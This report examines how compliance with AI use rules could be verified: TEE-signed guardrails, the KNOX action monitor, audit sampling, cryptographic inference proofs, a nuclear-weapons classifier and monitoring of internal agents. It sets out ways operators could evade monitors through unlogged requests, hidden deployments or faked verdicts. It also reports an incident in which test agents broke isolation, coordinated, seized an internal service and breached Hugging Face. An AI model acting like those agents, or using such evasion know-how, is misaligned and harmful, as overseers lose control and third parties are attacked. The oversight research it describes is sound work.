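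Each country has reasons to distrust the arrangement. Y might study the classifier to learn how to word a forbidden request so that it passes, so Scher and Thiergart want to hide both its workings and its verdicts from Y. But Y would then be running a rival's secret program, and that program could send out information through its verdicts. The example site produces about a billion replies a day, so even one bit per request would add up to 125 MB a day, or roughly 20 million words of text. Y could reduce this leak by releasing one verdict for a large batch of requests instead of one for each.

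The two countries also need a rule that a program can apply. A ban on all content about cybersecurity is easier to enforce than a ban on content used for offensive cyber operations, but it would block much legitimate work. Any classifier makes mistakes, so someone has to review the requests it flags, which may be hard to do without exposing secrets.

The main obstacle is ensuring that every request passes through the classifier. One option is for the verifier to build the system so that the model can't run, or at least can't produce a valid proof, without the check. The other is to let the operator run the model and the classifier as it likes, then recompute a sample of the verdicts.

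### A signed proof with each answer

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system of the first type for AI agents that serve the public. A developer may advertise a guardrail, meaning a safety check on what the agent says and does, and then skip it. Users can't see whether it ran, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's instructions to prove it. The system works as follows:

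1. The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper, which is also public. The wrapper is a program that handles everything going into and out of the agent.
2. A trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area of a chip, loads the wrapper and records its hash.
3. The developer loads the private agent into the TEE, where the wrapper controls it.
4. A user sends a request. The agent writes an answer and the guardrail checks it.
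5. The TEE signs a statement containing the hash of the wrapper and a second hash computed from the request and the response.
6. The user checks the signature, compares the wrapper's hash with one computed from the published code, and recomputes the second hash. If everything matches, that wrapper produced that response to that request.

The researchers tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on an Amazon cloud server. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as the model and tried two guardrails: Llama Guard 3, which screens for unsafe content, and Loki, which checks facts against the web. The guardrails and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower than on an ordinary server. The paper gives the average as 34%, although its four figures average 30%. Signing the statement took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about five milliseconds.

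The server cost about 19 cents an hour, while an ordinary one that could run the agent cost about one cent. The difference, a factor of 18.5, arises because the TEE has to keep the whole system in memory. Neither machine ran the AI model, which would normally be the largest expense.

Jin and colleagues also simulated tampering. They changed the guardrail's code ten times, and the signed statement and the response a hundred times each, and the user's check caught every change. These tests show that the software works as designed, but they provide little evidence about its security against an attacker who breaks into the TEE itself.

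They warn against advertising proof that the guardrail ran as proof of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard caught only 54% of the unsafe messages, so a valid signature could easily accompany an answer that the guardrail should have stopped. An agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper to avoid the guardrail, so they suggest that developers load only written instructions, not executable code, into the TEE. The guardrail has to be public too, so a dishonest developer can test wordings against it until one gets through. Scher and Thiergart hope to prevent this by hiding the classifier from the operator.

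A verifier of rules on use faces two further problems. First, GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard ran outside the TEE, on other companies' servers that the wrapper reached over the internet. The signature therefore shows that the wrapper consulted them, but not that anyone monitors the replicas of GPT-5.1, which can also answer customers who don't use the wrapper. Second, the system relies on the user to notice a missing proof. Someone who wants honest financial advice has a reason to ask for one, but someone who wants help with a weapon would prefer to go without it.

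### Checking an agent's actions before they happen

A check on an agent's final answer may come too late if the agent has already sent an email or deleted a file. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a system that checks each action before the agent carries it out. The system is designed for regulatory sandboxes, isolated environments for testing AI systems before release. The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one sandbox.

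In KNOX, one model, the planner, turns the user's request into an ordered list of expected actions, along with the laws that apply and the operations that each tool may perform on the computer. Another model, the executor, does the work. Whenever the executor proposes an action, a monitor inside the TEE compares it with the list and blocks it if it doesn't match. The monitor records every action and verdict in a chain of hashes:

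cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, i, mᵢ),

where H is the hash function, i is the position of the record and mᵢ is the hash of its contents. Each value depends on the one before, so anyone who deletes or alters a record changes every later value. A single hardware signature on a summary of the chain then covers the whole run.

The researchers tested three executors, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, on simulated versions of tools such as email. The monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. It was less reliable at deciding whether an action broke a privacy law, because that decision comes from another language model. It blocked all unlawful disclosures by two executors but only 82% of those by the third, and it wrongly blocked 4% to 10% of lawful ones.

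A tool's own code can also perform prohibited operations that the monitor can't detect. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of the prohibited operations, and adding operating system restrictions stopped the rest. However, the hardware signature doesn't directly confirm that the operating system installed those restrictions, and Duddu and colleagues leave this gap for future work.

All this added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from using a TEE, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. Unlike in the guardrail experiment, the models ran inside protected hardware, so the signed record can tie each action to the hash of a particular model's weights. For a given machine, this is much closer to what the second condition requires.

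But a good result in a sandbox test doesn't show which requests will go through a monitor after release. KNOX would also be awkward in everyday use, because the monitor blocks an agent that departs from its plan, even when it has found a better way to do the task. This matters less in a sandbox, where a regulator mainly wants to know how often the agent strays. The study also uses a fairly limited attacker, who plants misleading text in web pages and messages that the agent reads.

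### What a hardware signature can miss

Experts doubt that TEEs can protect their secrets from an owner with physical access to the chips, and a state under inspection has that access. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), a post from a MIRI fellowship, discusses several other weaknesses that would remain even if the chips were physically secure.

The signature covers only what the hardware has hashed. If the operator can turn the classifier off with a launch setting that the hash doesn't include, the signature looks the same whether the classifier is on or off. The security company Trail of Bits stressed such omissions as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's system for private AI. Software can also change after the TEE has hashed it, for instance if someone exploits an operating system flaw while the model is running.

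A correct hash is of little use to a verifier who doesn't know what the program does. The verifier needs the source code and must confirm that it produces the program with that hash. Ideally anyone could rebuild the program and get an identical file, but most software doesn't allow this, and AI companies keep much of their inference software secret.

The manufacturer is another weak point. Chipmakers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA create or certify the keys that TEEs use for signing. Anyone who controls those keys could, in principle, sign a false statement that particular software had run.

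Gloria Z is nonetheless fairly hopeful, because companies already have commercial reasons to solve many of these problems. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil use TEEs to convince customers that nobody at the company can read their conversations with an AI. A customer's app checks the hardware's signature before it sends any data, and an auditor could make a very similar check for a classifier. But leading models don't fit in a single TEE, so the protection has to cover many chips and the connections between them.

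### Chips that wait for permission

With Proof-of-Guardrail, an operator who skips the check still gets an answer, but without a valid proof. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter design in which the operator would get no answer. A TEE on an ordinary processor runs a classifier that an international body has approved, then signs each batch of requests that passes. The AI chips, perhaps using the tamper-resistant FlexHEG processors described earlier, process a batch only if it has that signature.

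The chip would also have to confirm that the batch in its memory is the one the classifier approved. Otherwise an operator could get permission for a harmless batch and run a different one. The model writes its answer after the chip has received permission, so the classifier also has to check the output before it leaves the server, in case an innocent-looking question produced a dangerous answer.

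In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of these methods as medium and estimated that developing them would take one to four years, which puts the upper end of their estimate at late 2028. They thought the methods would probably need more secure chips than those available.

### Re-running a sample of verdicts

The verifier can check oversight afterwards, without chips that can refuse to work. The operator keeps a log of every request, response and verdict, and commits to it by giving the verifier its hash. After receiving the hash, the verifier chooses entries at random. A data centre that both sides trust runs the classifier on those entries again and compares the new verdicts with the logged ones. Scher and Thiergart say that building a data centre trusted by both rivals would be "a tall order".

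If the classifier uses less than 10% as much compute as the model, re-running it on 1% of requests adds less than 0.1% to the compute used for inference, or the work of about 12 servers at the example site. To confirm that the model wrote the logged responses, the verifier could also re-run the model on the same sample, which would bring the total added compute to about 1%.

If the verifier audits a share f of the log, chosen at random, and the log contains k unchecked requests, the chance of catching at least one is

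1 − (1 − f)^k.

An audit of 1% of requests has about a 95% chance of catching an operator who left 300 requests unchecked. The chance is under 10% if the operator left only 10 unchecked.

| Share of log audited | 10 unchecked requests | 300 unchecked requests | 3,000 unchecked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 1% | 10% (9.6%) | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

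The total number of requests doesn't affect these probabilities, but it does affect how many requests the verifier must audit, since 1% of a billion is 10 million. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 10 unchecked requests, the verifier would have to audit about 26% of the log.

Sampling therefore works well against a company that routinely skips the classifier to save money, but badly against a government that skips it only for a few important questions. A few good answers might be all that a weapons project run by experts needs.

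The formula also assumes that the audit detects every unchecked request it samples. That assumption may fail if the classifier's only verdicts are "permitted" and "not permitted". An operator could switch the classifier off and record "permitted" for every request. When the trusted data centre re-ran the classifier, its verdict would match the record for every harmless request, so the audit would expose the deception only if it sampled a request that the classifier flags.

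If the classifier catches only 5% of forbidden requests, the low rate considered earlier, then 300 forbidden requests and an audit of 1% give

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)^300 ≈ 14%.

To avoid this problem, the classifier could attach to each verdict a code that the operator can't work out without running the classifier. Scher and Thiergart propose hiding the verdicts for another reason, but this might serve the same purpose. A detailed numerical score would also be hard to guess, but the verifier would have to allow for small differences in scores between machines.

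### Requests that never reach the log

A verifier can only sample requests that are in the log, so sampling cannot catch unlogged requests, however many there are.

Suppose a site logs a million requests a day from its customers, while a ministry sends another 200 straight to one of the servers, bypassing the log. The verifier could re-run every verdict in the log and find no errors, because every entry is accurate. A chain of hashes like the one in KNOX would show that an entry had been deleted, but not that one had never been added. Honest customers could help by checking that their own requests appear in the log, but the ministry wouldn't report that its requests are missing.

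Hardware signatures have the same limitation. Gloria Z explains that a machine that has produced a valid signature for one deployment can start a second one with a different model and no monitoring. The two are isolated, so the software in the first can't detect the second. In her example, an operator with 10,000 chips appears to use all of them for permitted work but diverts 1% of their capacity. She is concerned that this capacity could be used for a forbidden training run, which would take about 100 days, but it could also run a dozen hidden copies of a model like Kimi K2.5.

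Proving the second condition therefore depends on the first. The verifier needs a record of each server's traffic that the operator can't edit, which network taps might provide. The verifier also needs good reason to believe that no other servers are running the model, which is why Scher and Thiergart combine the classifier with keeping the weights in one data centre and closely monitoring every chip there.

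### Proofs from mathematics instead of hardware

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a verdict came from the agreed classifier without revealing the request or the classifier's weights. The verifier checks the proof mathematically, so this method needs neither a TEE nor a data centre that both sides trust.

Producing a cryptographic proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). This is because proof systems add demanding operations to every small step of the computation. One system, zkLLM, needs about 15 minutes to prove a single inference by a model of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would need more than 10,000 machines producing proofs around the clock. Proving only the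 classifier's work might not help much, because Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, isn't much smaller than the models zkLLM handles.

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much cheaper method that checks only a small part of the computation. In a neural network, the value of each unit depends on units in the layer before:

aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ aᵢ),

where aⱼ is the value of unit j, the aᵢ are the values of the units that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the model's weights and φ is a fixed function. The check has four steps:

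1. The operator runs the model and commits to the values of all its units.
2. The verifier picks a random unit in the last layer. The operator reveals its value and the values that feed into it.
3. The verifier uses the genuine weights to check that these values fit the equation.
4. The verifier picks one of the units that feed into it and repeats the check, continuing back to the original input.

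If the operator used a different model, some values along the path probably won't fit the genuine weights. The researchers considered a simpler test that checks one random unit anywhere in the network. But differences between models appeared mainly in the later layers, so a random check could easily miss them. A path that starts at the output passes through those layers, and it ends at the input, which the operator can't change.

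This cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds each, a single machine could produce a million proofs in under three hours.

| | Full cryptographic proof | Sampled path |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the computation checked | Every step | A few units in each layer |
| Time to produce | About 15 minutes with zkLLM, for up to 13 billion parameters | Milliseconds |
| Main guarantee | The result is exactly right | A substantially different model would probably be caught |
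| Information revealed | None, if the proof is zero-knowledge | Some of the model's internal values |

The weaker guarantee is a serious drawback for checking a classifier, because the formal argument covers only an operator who substitutes a model that behaves very differently. An operator who wants to get one request through would instead run the right classifier and change a single verdict. The researchers tried to forge the internal values in several ways, including swapping the model's output scores, and none escaped detection. This is encouraging, but they tested only small image classifiers and Llama-2-7B, and a state could put far more effort into a forgery. A rival might also refuse to reveal its model's internal values, though the researchers think they could hide these with some extra overhead.

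They describe another protocol that may suit rival states better. Two computers run the same model, and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, the protocol repeatedly narrows the disputed part of the computation to a single step that the verifier can check. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size, so if each round halved the disputed part, a trillion steps would take about 40 rounds. In Cankaya's treaty design, computers trusted by different sides already repeat the same request, and a protocol like this could help settle which of them is wrong.

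### How ready these methods are

Ansari's September 2026 survey is the broadest assessment of methods for governing inference. It considers how each of twenty methods would hold up against twelve types of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles: developer, deployer, user and someone who modifies the model. None of the methods is adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model. Fifteen have a basis in commercial technology, but the other five include the three that would give an outsider technical proof that a particular computation took place.

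| Method | Readiness | Adequate | Partly adequate | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering outputs | Technology in commercial use | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| TEE attestation of inference | About 2 to 3 years | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Hardware certificate for each output | About 5 to 10 years | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | About 5 to 10 years | 0 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

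The figure of fifteen could be misleading. Ansari rates output filtering as deployable because AI companies already do it, but he does not mean that an outsider can verify that the filter ran on every request.

The survey has one author, and the second rater's check covered only seven methods, so the measured agreement between the two raters doesn't mean very much. Cohen's kappa, a measure of that agreement, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted for less and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

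Ansari also relied on documentation from just four providers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. In that documentation, he found no provider offering TEE-protected inference through its API. He attributes this to product decisions rather than missing technology. The private AI services from Apple and WhatsApp support that explanation and suggest his estimate of two to three years may be cautious for a company that wants to cooperate.

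The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, is more optimistic. It lists compliance with safety measures among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. But its methods include audits that require some access and trust. A regulator with access to a company's servers can already inspect the classifier and test whether sample requests go through it. Ansari's pessimism seems better founded when a state controls the servers and wants to deceive the inspectors.

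## How can it be shown that no copy is used for weapons work?

Even if a verifier knows every running copy of a model and has proof that a classifier checked every request, it may still not know whether anyone used the model to help build a weapon. Knowing this also depends on how well the classifier recognises weapons work and what the rule counts as weapons work.

### Subject and purpose

Much of the knowledge used to make weapons also has peaceful uses. Nuclear reactors and bombs rely on some of the same physics, and a description of a software flaw can help an engineer fix it or an intruder exploit it. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a weapons classifier's task as distinguishing a scientist who asks about reactors from a spy who wants weapons secrets. But the two may ask some of the same questions in the same words.

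This is why a ban on content used for offensive cyber operations is harder to enforce than a ban on all cybersecurity content. A classifier can recognise the subject, but the purpose depends on what somebody does with the answer afterwards. Even the more sophisticated classifier that Scher and Thiergart think the narrower ban needs would help only if the text contained some sign of the purpose. In terms of probability,

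odds of weapons work after reading a request = odds before × P(request | weapons work) / P(request | legitimate work).

If weapons makers and legitimate users are equally likely to send a particular request, the verifier cannot infer its purpose by reading it. As a compromise, experts could list specific warning signs.

| Rule | What the classifier has to recognise | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
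| No content about cybersecurity | The subject | Blocks defenders as well as attackers |
| No content used for offensive cyber operations | What the user will do with the answer | The text may give no sign of it |
| No content that matches a list of warning signs | The listed signs | The list may be incomplete, and parts of it may be secret |

A weapons project also consists of many requests, and most of them might look ordinary even to an expert. Its purpose may become clear only to someone who reads weeks of them together. Ansari lists queries spread across many user identities as one of the threats specific to inference. To connect such requests, a company would have to keep records of who asked what. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology.

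### A classifier for nuclear weapons

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs at a secrecy level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic used that list to build the classifier.

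NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless. NNSA checked the results, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts.

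These figures are more informative about misses than about false alarms. Since all the errors were misses, the share h of harmful prompts in the test follows from

0.052 × h = 0.038, so h ≈ 0.73.

If there were 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and about 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed 11 of the harmful ones. A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a 92% chance of flagging none of the 81 harmless prompts, and one with a rate of 3.6% would still have a 5% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, the testers would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

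When Anthropic applied the classifier to a percentage of real conversations, it wrongly flagged some that were only about the news during events in the Middle East. A second step, in which software summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running, which made this a useful blind check. However, the company's announcement gives no error rates for real conversations, so outsiders can't tell how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

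The results cover only nuclear weapons, and a verifier shouldn't assume similar accuracy for biological or chemical ones. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare, but questions about microbes and chemicals are presumably much more common, because students, doctors and farmers ask them. The same false-alarm rate would therefore flag many more harmless questions. Classifiers for those weapons need their own tests, with large and realistic sets of harmless questions.

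### Would a weak classifier be enough?

A much less accurate classifier might still be enough if, as Scher and Thiergart expect, a violator needs many requests and a single detection has serious consequences under a treaty. If the classifier catches each forbidden request with probability d, independently of the others, the number of requests that gives it a 95% chance of catching at least one is

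n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − d).

| Share of forbidden requests caught | Requests for a 95% chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |

Scher and Thiergart present this as an argument and don't test its assumptions.

The calculation covers only requests that the classifier has some chance of recognising, and even a long project may send few of these. Suppose a project sends 200 requests, but only ten contain any sign of weapons work. A classifier that catches 5% of such requests has a 40% chance of catching at least one of the ten. If all 200 contained such signs, it would almost certainly catch at least one.

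The misses are also unlikely to be independent. A classifier may miss a request because its training examples covered the subject poorly, and it may then miss the project's other requests too, since they are probably about the same subject. Suppose two classifiers each catch 5% of forbidden requests on average. The first has a 5% chance of catching each request, whatever the project. The second catches half the requests from one project in ten and none from the others. If a project makes 200 forbidden requests, the first classifier would miss all of them less than once in 20,000 times, while the second would miss all of them 90% of the time.

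An average such as Anthropic's 94.8% can't show how evenly a classifier's misses are spread. Testers could find out by simulating whole projects and reporting the share of projects caught.

The argument also assumes that the violator can't practice evading the classifier. A violator who can see its verdicts can learn from them, so the classifier may catch a far smaller share of the requests they eventually send than it caught in testing. Scher and Thiergart propose preventing this by hiding the classifier and its verdicts. They think hiding them is a standard problem, similar to protecting a company's secret code, and expect protected areas on AI chips to help, although those may not withstand a state that owns the chips.

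The assumption is more reasonable for a company's ordinary customers, because the company can keep the classifier on its own servers and suspend accounts that repeatedly trigger it. A customer who can't rehearse also doesn't know the detection rate and may decide that even a few requests are too risky.

### A million flags a day

One detection is enough only if somebody recognises it as genuine, which is difficult when there are many false alarms. The example site with 12,500 servers produces about a billion replies a day. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, the site will have

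10^9 × 0.001 = 1,000,000

false alarms a day. Suppose a weapons project sends 200 forbidden requests that day and the classifier catches 5% of them. The verifier would then have ten genuine detections among a million false alarms, so the chance that any particular flag is genuine would be about 1 in 100,000. Even if the classifier caught all 200, the chance would only be about 1 in 5,000.

If a classifier detected 5% of forbidden requests, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100 million requests for half of its flags to be correct. A classifier that misses many forbidden requests is therefore useful only if it almost never flags harmless ones. Many classifiers score each request, and developers can reduce false alarms by raising the score that triggers a flag, but the classifier then misses more forbidden requests. Scher and Thiergart give a good reason to accept those extra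 misses, but they don't show that a low enough false-alarm rate is achievable.

At two minutes each, reviewing a million flags would take about 33,000 hours, or one day's work for nearly 4,200 people. If an automated second step like Anthropic's cleared 99% of the false alarms, about 42 people could review the rest, but that step might also clear some of the genuine flags. Reviewing a random 1% of the flags would also take about 42 people, but would have only a 10% chance of including any of the ten genuine ones.

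Anthropic's experience suggests that false alarms may also come in bursts. In a nuclear crisis, many people would ask AI models about nuclear weapons, so reviewers would face the most false alarms just when governments most wanted a reliable answer.

The flagged requests might also contain trade secrets or government plans. Scher and Thiergart propose a multinational committee. Isolated computers would stop its members from taking files away, but the members could still remember what they read. With a million false alarms a day, officials from a rival state could see a great deal of sensitive material from requests that broke no rule. Anthropic and NNSA avoided this problem by using artificial prompts to test a classifier, but reviewers can't use artificial prompts to determine whether a real request was a violation.

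Scher and Thiergart also suggest a jointly built AI system that reads sensitive material and reports only a harmless conclusion. In 2024 they rated the feasibility of such systems as medium and estimated that development would take one to four years. They warn that models capable enough for some of this work may not be trustworthy, and that they would have to resist jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model break its rules.

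The accused state could say that a flagged request came from a civilian laboratory, and even a careful review of the text might not disprove this. A flag therefore seems more useful as a reason to inspect the laboratory than as proof of a violation.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on reading requests

If a model couldn't help with weapons at all, a verifier could confirm this by testing a single copy, and nobody would need to read its users' requests. Scher and Thiergart discuss "knowledge unlearning", which means training a finished model further to reduce its abilities in a dangerous field. In 2024 they considered existing techniques insufficient and estimated that better ones would take one to five years to develop but might never work on advanced models. The changes might also have to survive later fine-tuning. Removing dual-use knowledge would also make the model less useful for peaceful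 work.

Developers can also train a model to refuse weapons work. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of intensive research could make 2024 models resistant to jailbreaks, but a state that holds the weights could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Research on preventing this mostly covers attackers who use less than 1% of the original training computation. A treaty would have to account for a state willing to use more than 100%, if it could do so in secret.

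Inspectors could instead look for the weapons. Scher and Thiergart rate inspections of military factories as highly feasible within two to four years, although governments may refuse them for political and privacy reasons. Inspectors would also find it difficult to look for a new kind of weapon without knowing its form. Finding a weapon wouldn't show whether AI had helped to make it, but that may not matter if the rule is meant to prevent the weapon.

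### When the user is the developer's own government

Governments also use AI in their own armed forces, so a domestic rule may have to let some users do work that it forbids to others. Such exemptions raise further problems in treaties. In 2026, disputes and agreements between AI developers and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, showed how much a developer can know about military work.

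The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence, based on facts that neither Anthropic nor the government disputed. Since March 2025, the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

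Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. Its usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the order, this policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. A senior official said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful use (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label will have less business*). In late February and early March 2026, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's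 products and designated the company a supply chain risk.

An internal memo justifying the designation claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic had an interest in denying this, but the government offered no evidence that the company had the access needed to do either, and it backed away from the claim in court. In August, the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its legal claims.

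On 25 September, a federal appeals court rejected Anthropic's challenge under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the designation and that one judge dissented. The two courts disagreed about the government's treatment of the company. Anthropic had told the appeals court too, in April, that it had no visibility into its deployed models and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

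Anthropic could still learn something about military use by talking to people. One of its executives asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in a particular operation, although according to the court's order, the record doesn't show what the concern was. A department official said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time to request exceptions to its restrictions. Under that arrangement, Anthropic would have known only about the cases in which the department called.

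OpenAI claims to have much more control. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a contract for classified work that the company reached on 27 February. OpenAI says its systems will let it "independently verify" that the department doesn't cross the company's red lines, which include mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

| | Claude Gov, according to the court record | OpenAI's agreement, according to OpenAI |
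|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms | Only in the cloud, not on devices in the field |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic can't see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Control after deployment | Anthropic can't change or stop the model | OpenAI keeps control of the safety measures |
| Developer's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearance take part |

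The evidence for OpenAI's arrangement is weaker because it comes from the company's own announcement. OpenAI doesn't say how accurate the classifiers are or whether its staff can read every flagged request on a classified network. In a leaked memo described in the court's order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the arrangement "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor, and Gold reports that he later apologised for the memo's contents.

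Still, a developer that runs the classifiers itself is better placed to detect violations than one that only supplies the model. Developer-run classifiers may become more important as the number of suppliers grows. According to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*, by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology on secret and top-secret networks.

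OpenAI's contract also contains terms that would be hard to apply with a classifier. The department may use the models "for all lawful purposes" but may not "intentionally" use them for domestic surveillance. Whether a use is lawful can depend on orders and legal authorisations that don't appear in the request, and intent may not appear there either. The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so a classifier would also have to account for those rules. OpenAI's staff might know some of this context. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department broke the terms, but it would have to learn of the violation from its classifiers, its staff or someone else's report.

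## Do developers know what all their own copies are doing?

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 shows that it is harder than it sounds for a developer to check its own copies. This should still be the easiest task any verifier has, because the developer can inspect every server and switch off anything.

### Thirty thousand agents at a time

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. This figure counts instances, not replicas. It covers only that platform, so it isn't a full list of running copies, and Anthropic doesn't present it as one.

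Staff can't follow that many agents themselves. Anthropic says Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Much of the detailed supervision therefore falls to software. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the company's figures for two monitoring systems. The first checks every action on the platform before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, which is at least

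10^9 / 47,000 ≈ 21,000 blocked decisions,

or nearly 700 a day. The second system looks for problems afterwards, including ones that develop gradually across several agents. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human, or one in 2,000.

All of these figures are self-reported. If they are accurate, Anthropic applies a monitor to every action on this platform, which meets the second condition. But the figures don't show how many harmful actions the monitor allowed. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful actions.

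To estimate how many harmful actions the monitor missed, reviewers would have to examine a random sample of the actions it allowed. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in a million was harmful, they would have to check about three million and find none that were. Even then, a billion allowed actions could include nearly 1,000 harmful ones. Planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches would take less work, but the result would apply only to violations like those planted.

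### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models with ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. It ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full abilities.

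The isolation failed, and about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review led by a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on the site's production servers and downloaded private code. Most were running a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and others GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

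Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach, and on 16 July it disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken in. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

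OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face breach partly by luck. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July concerned different activity, inside the company's own network. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found an OpenAI server's address in its own investigation, so it might eventually have traced the attack itself. OpenAI went public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure and ten days after the break-in began, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

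OpenAI knew about the copies involved, because it had started the agents itself, on its own machines, as part of a planned test. But it didn't know what they were doing, so the main failure was in oversight.

Whether OpenAI failed the second condition depends on what oversight it intended. It deliberately left out the classifiers and relied on isolation and network monitoring instead. In that sense, the intended oversight was in place on the agents but didn't work. A rule on internal use would have to specify what a developer must do when it turns off its usual safeguards for a test. Otherwise the developer could comply while running its most dangerous copies with the least supervision.

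### Warnings that didn't stop the test

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some earlier warning signs and failed to act on others. The table gives the main dates from OpenAI's report.

| Event | First noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start leaving one another messages on 12 May and reach the internet by 26 May | By an internal team, around 26 May | No shutdown reported |
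| Agents take administrator control of an internal software service on 26 June | A monitoring tool flags related activity on 27 June | Staff trace it to ExploitGym but let the test continue |
| The service stops working late on 4 July | An alert on 5 July leads staff to the takeover | Staff rebuild the service, and cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | By Hugging Face, which discloses it on 16 July | OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July |
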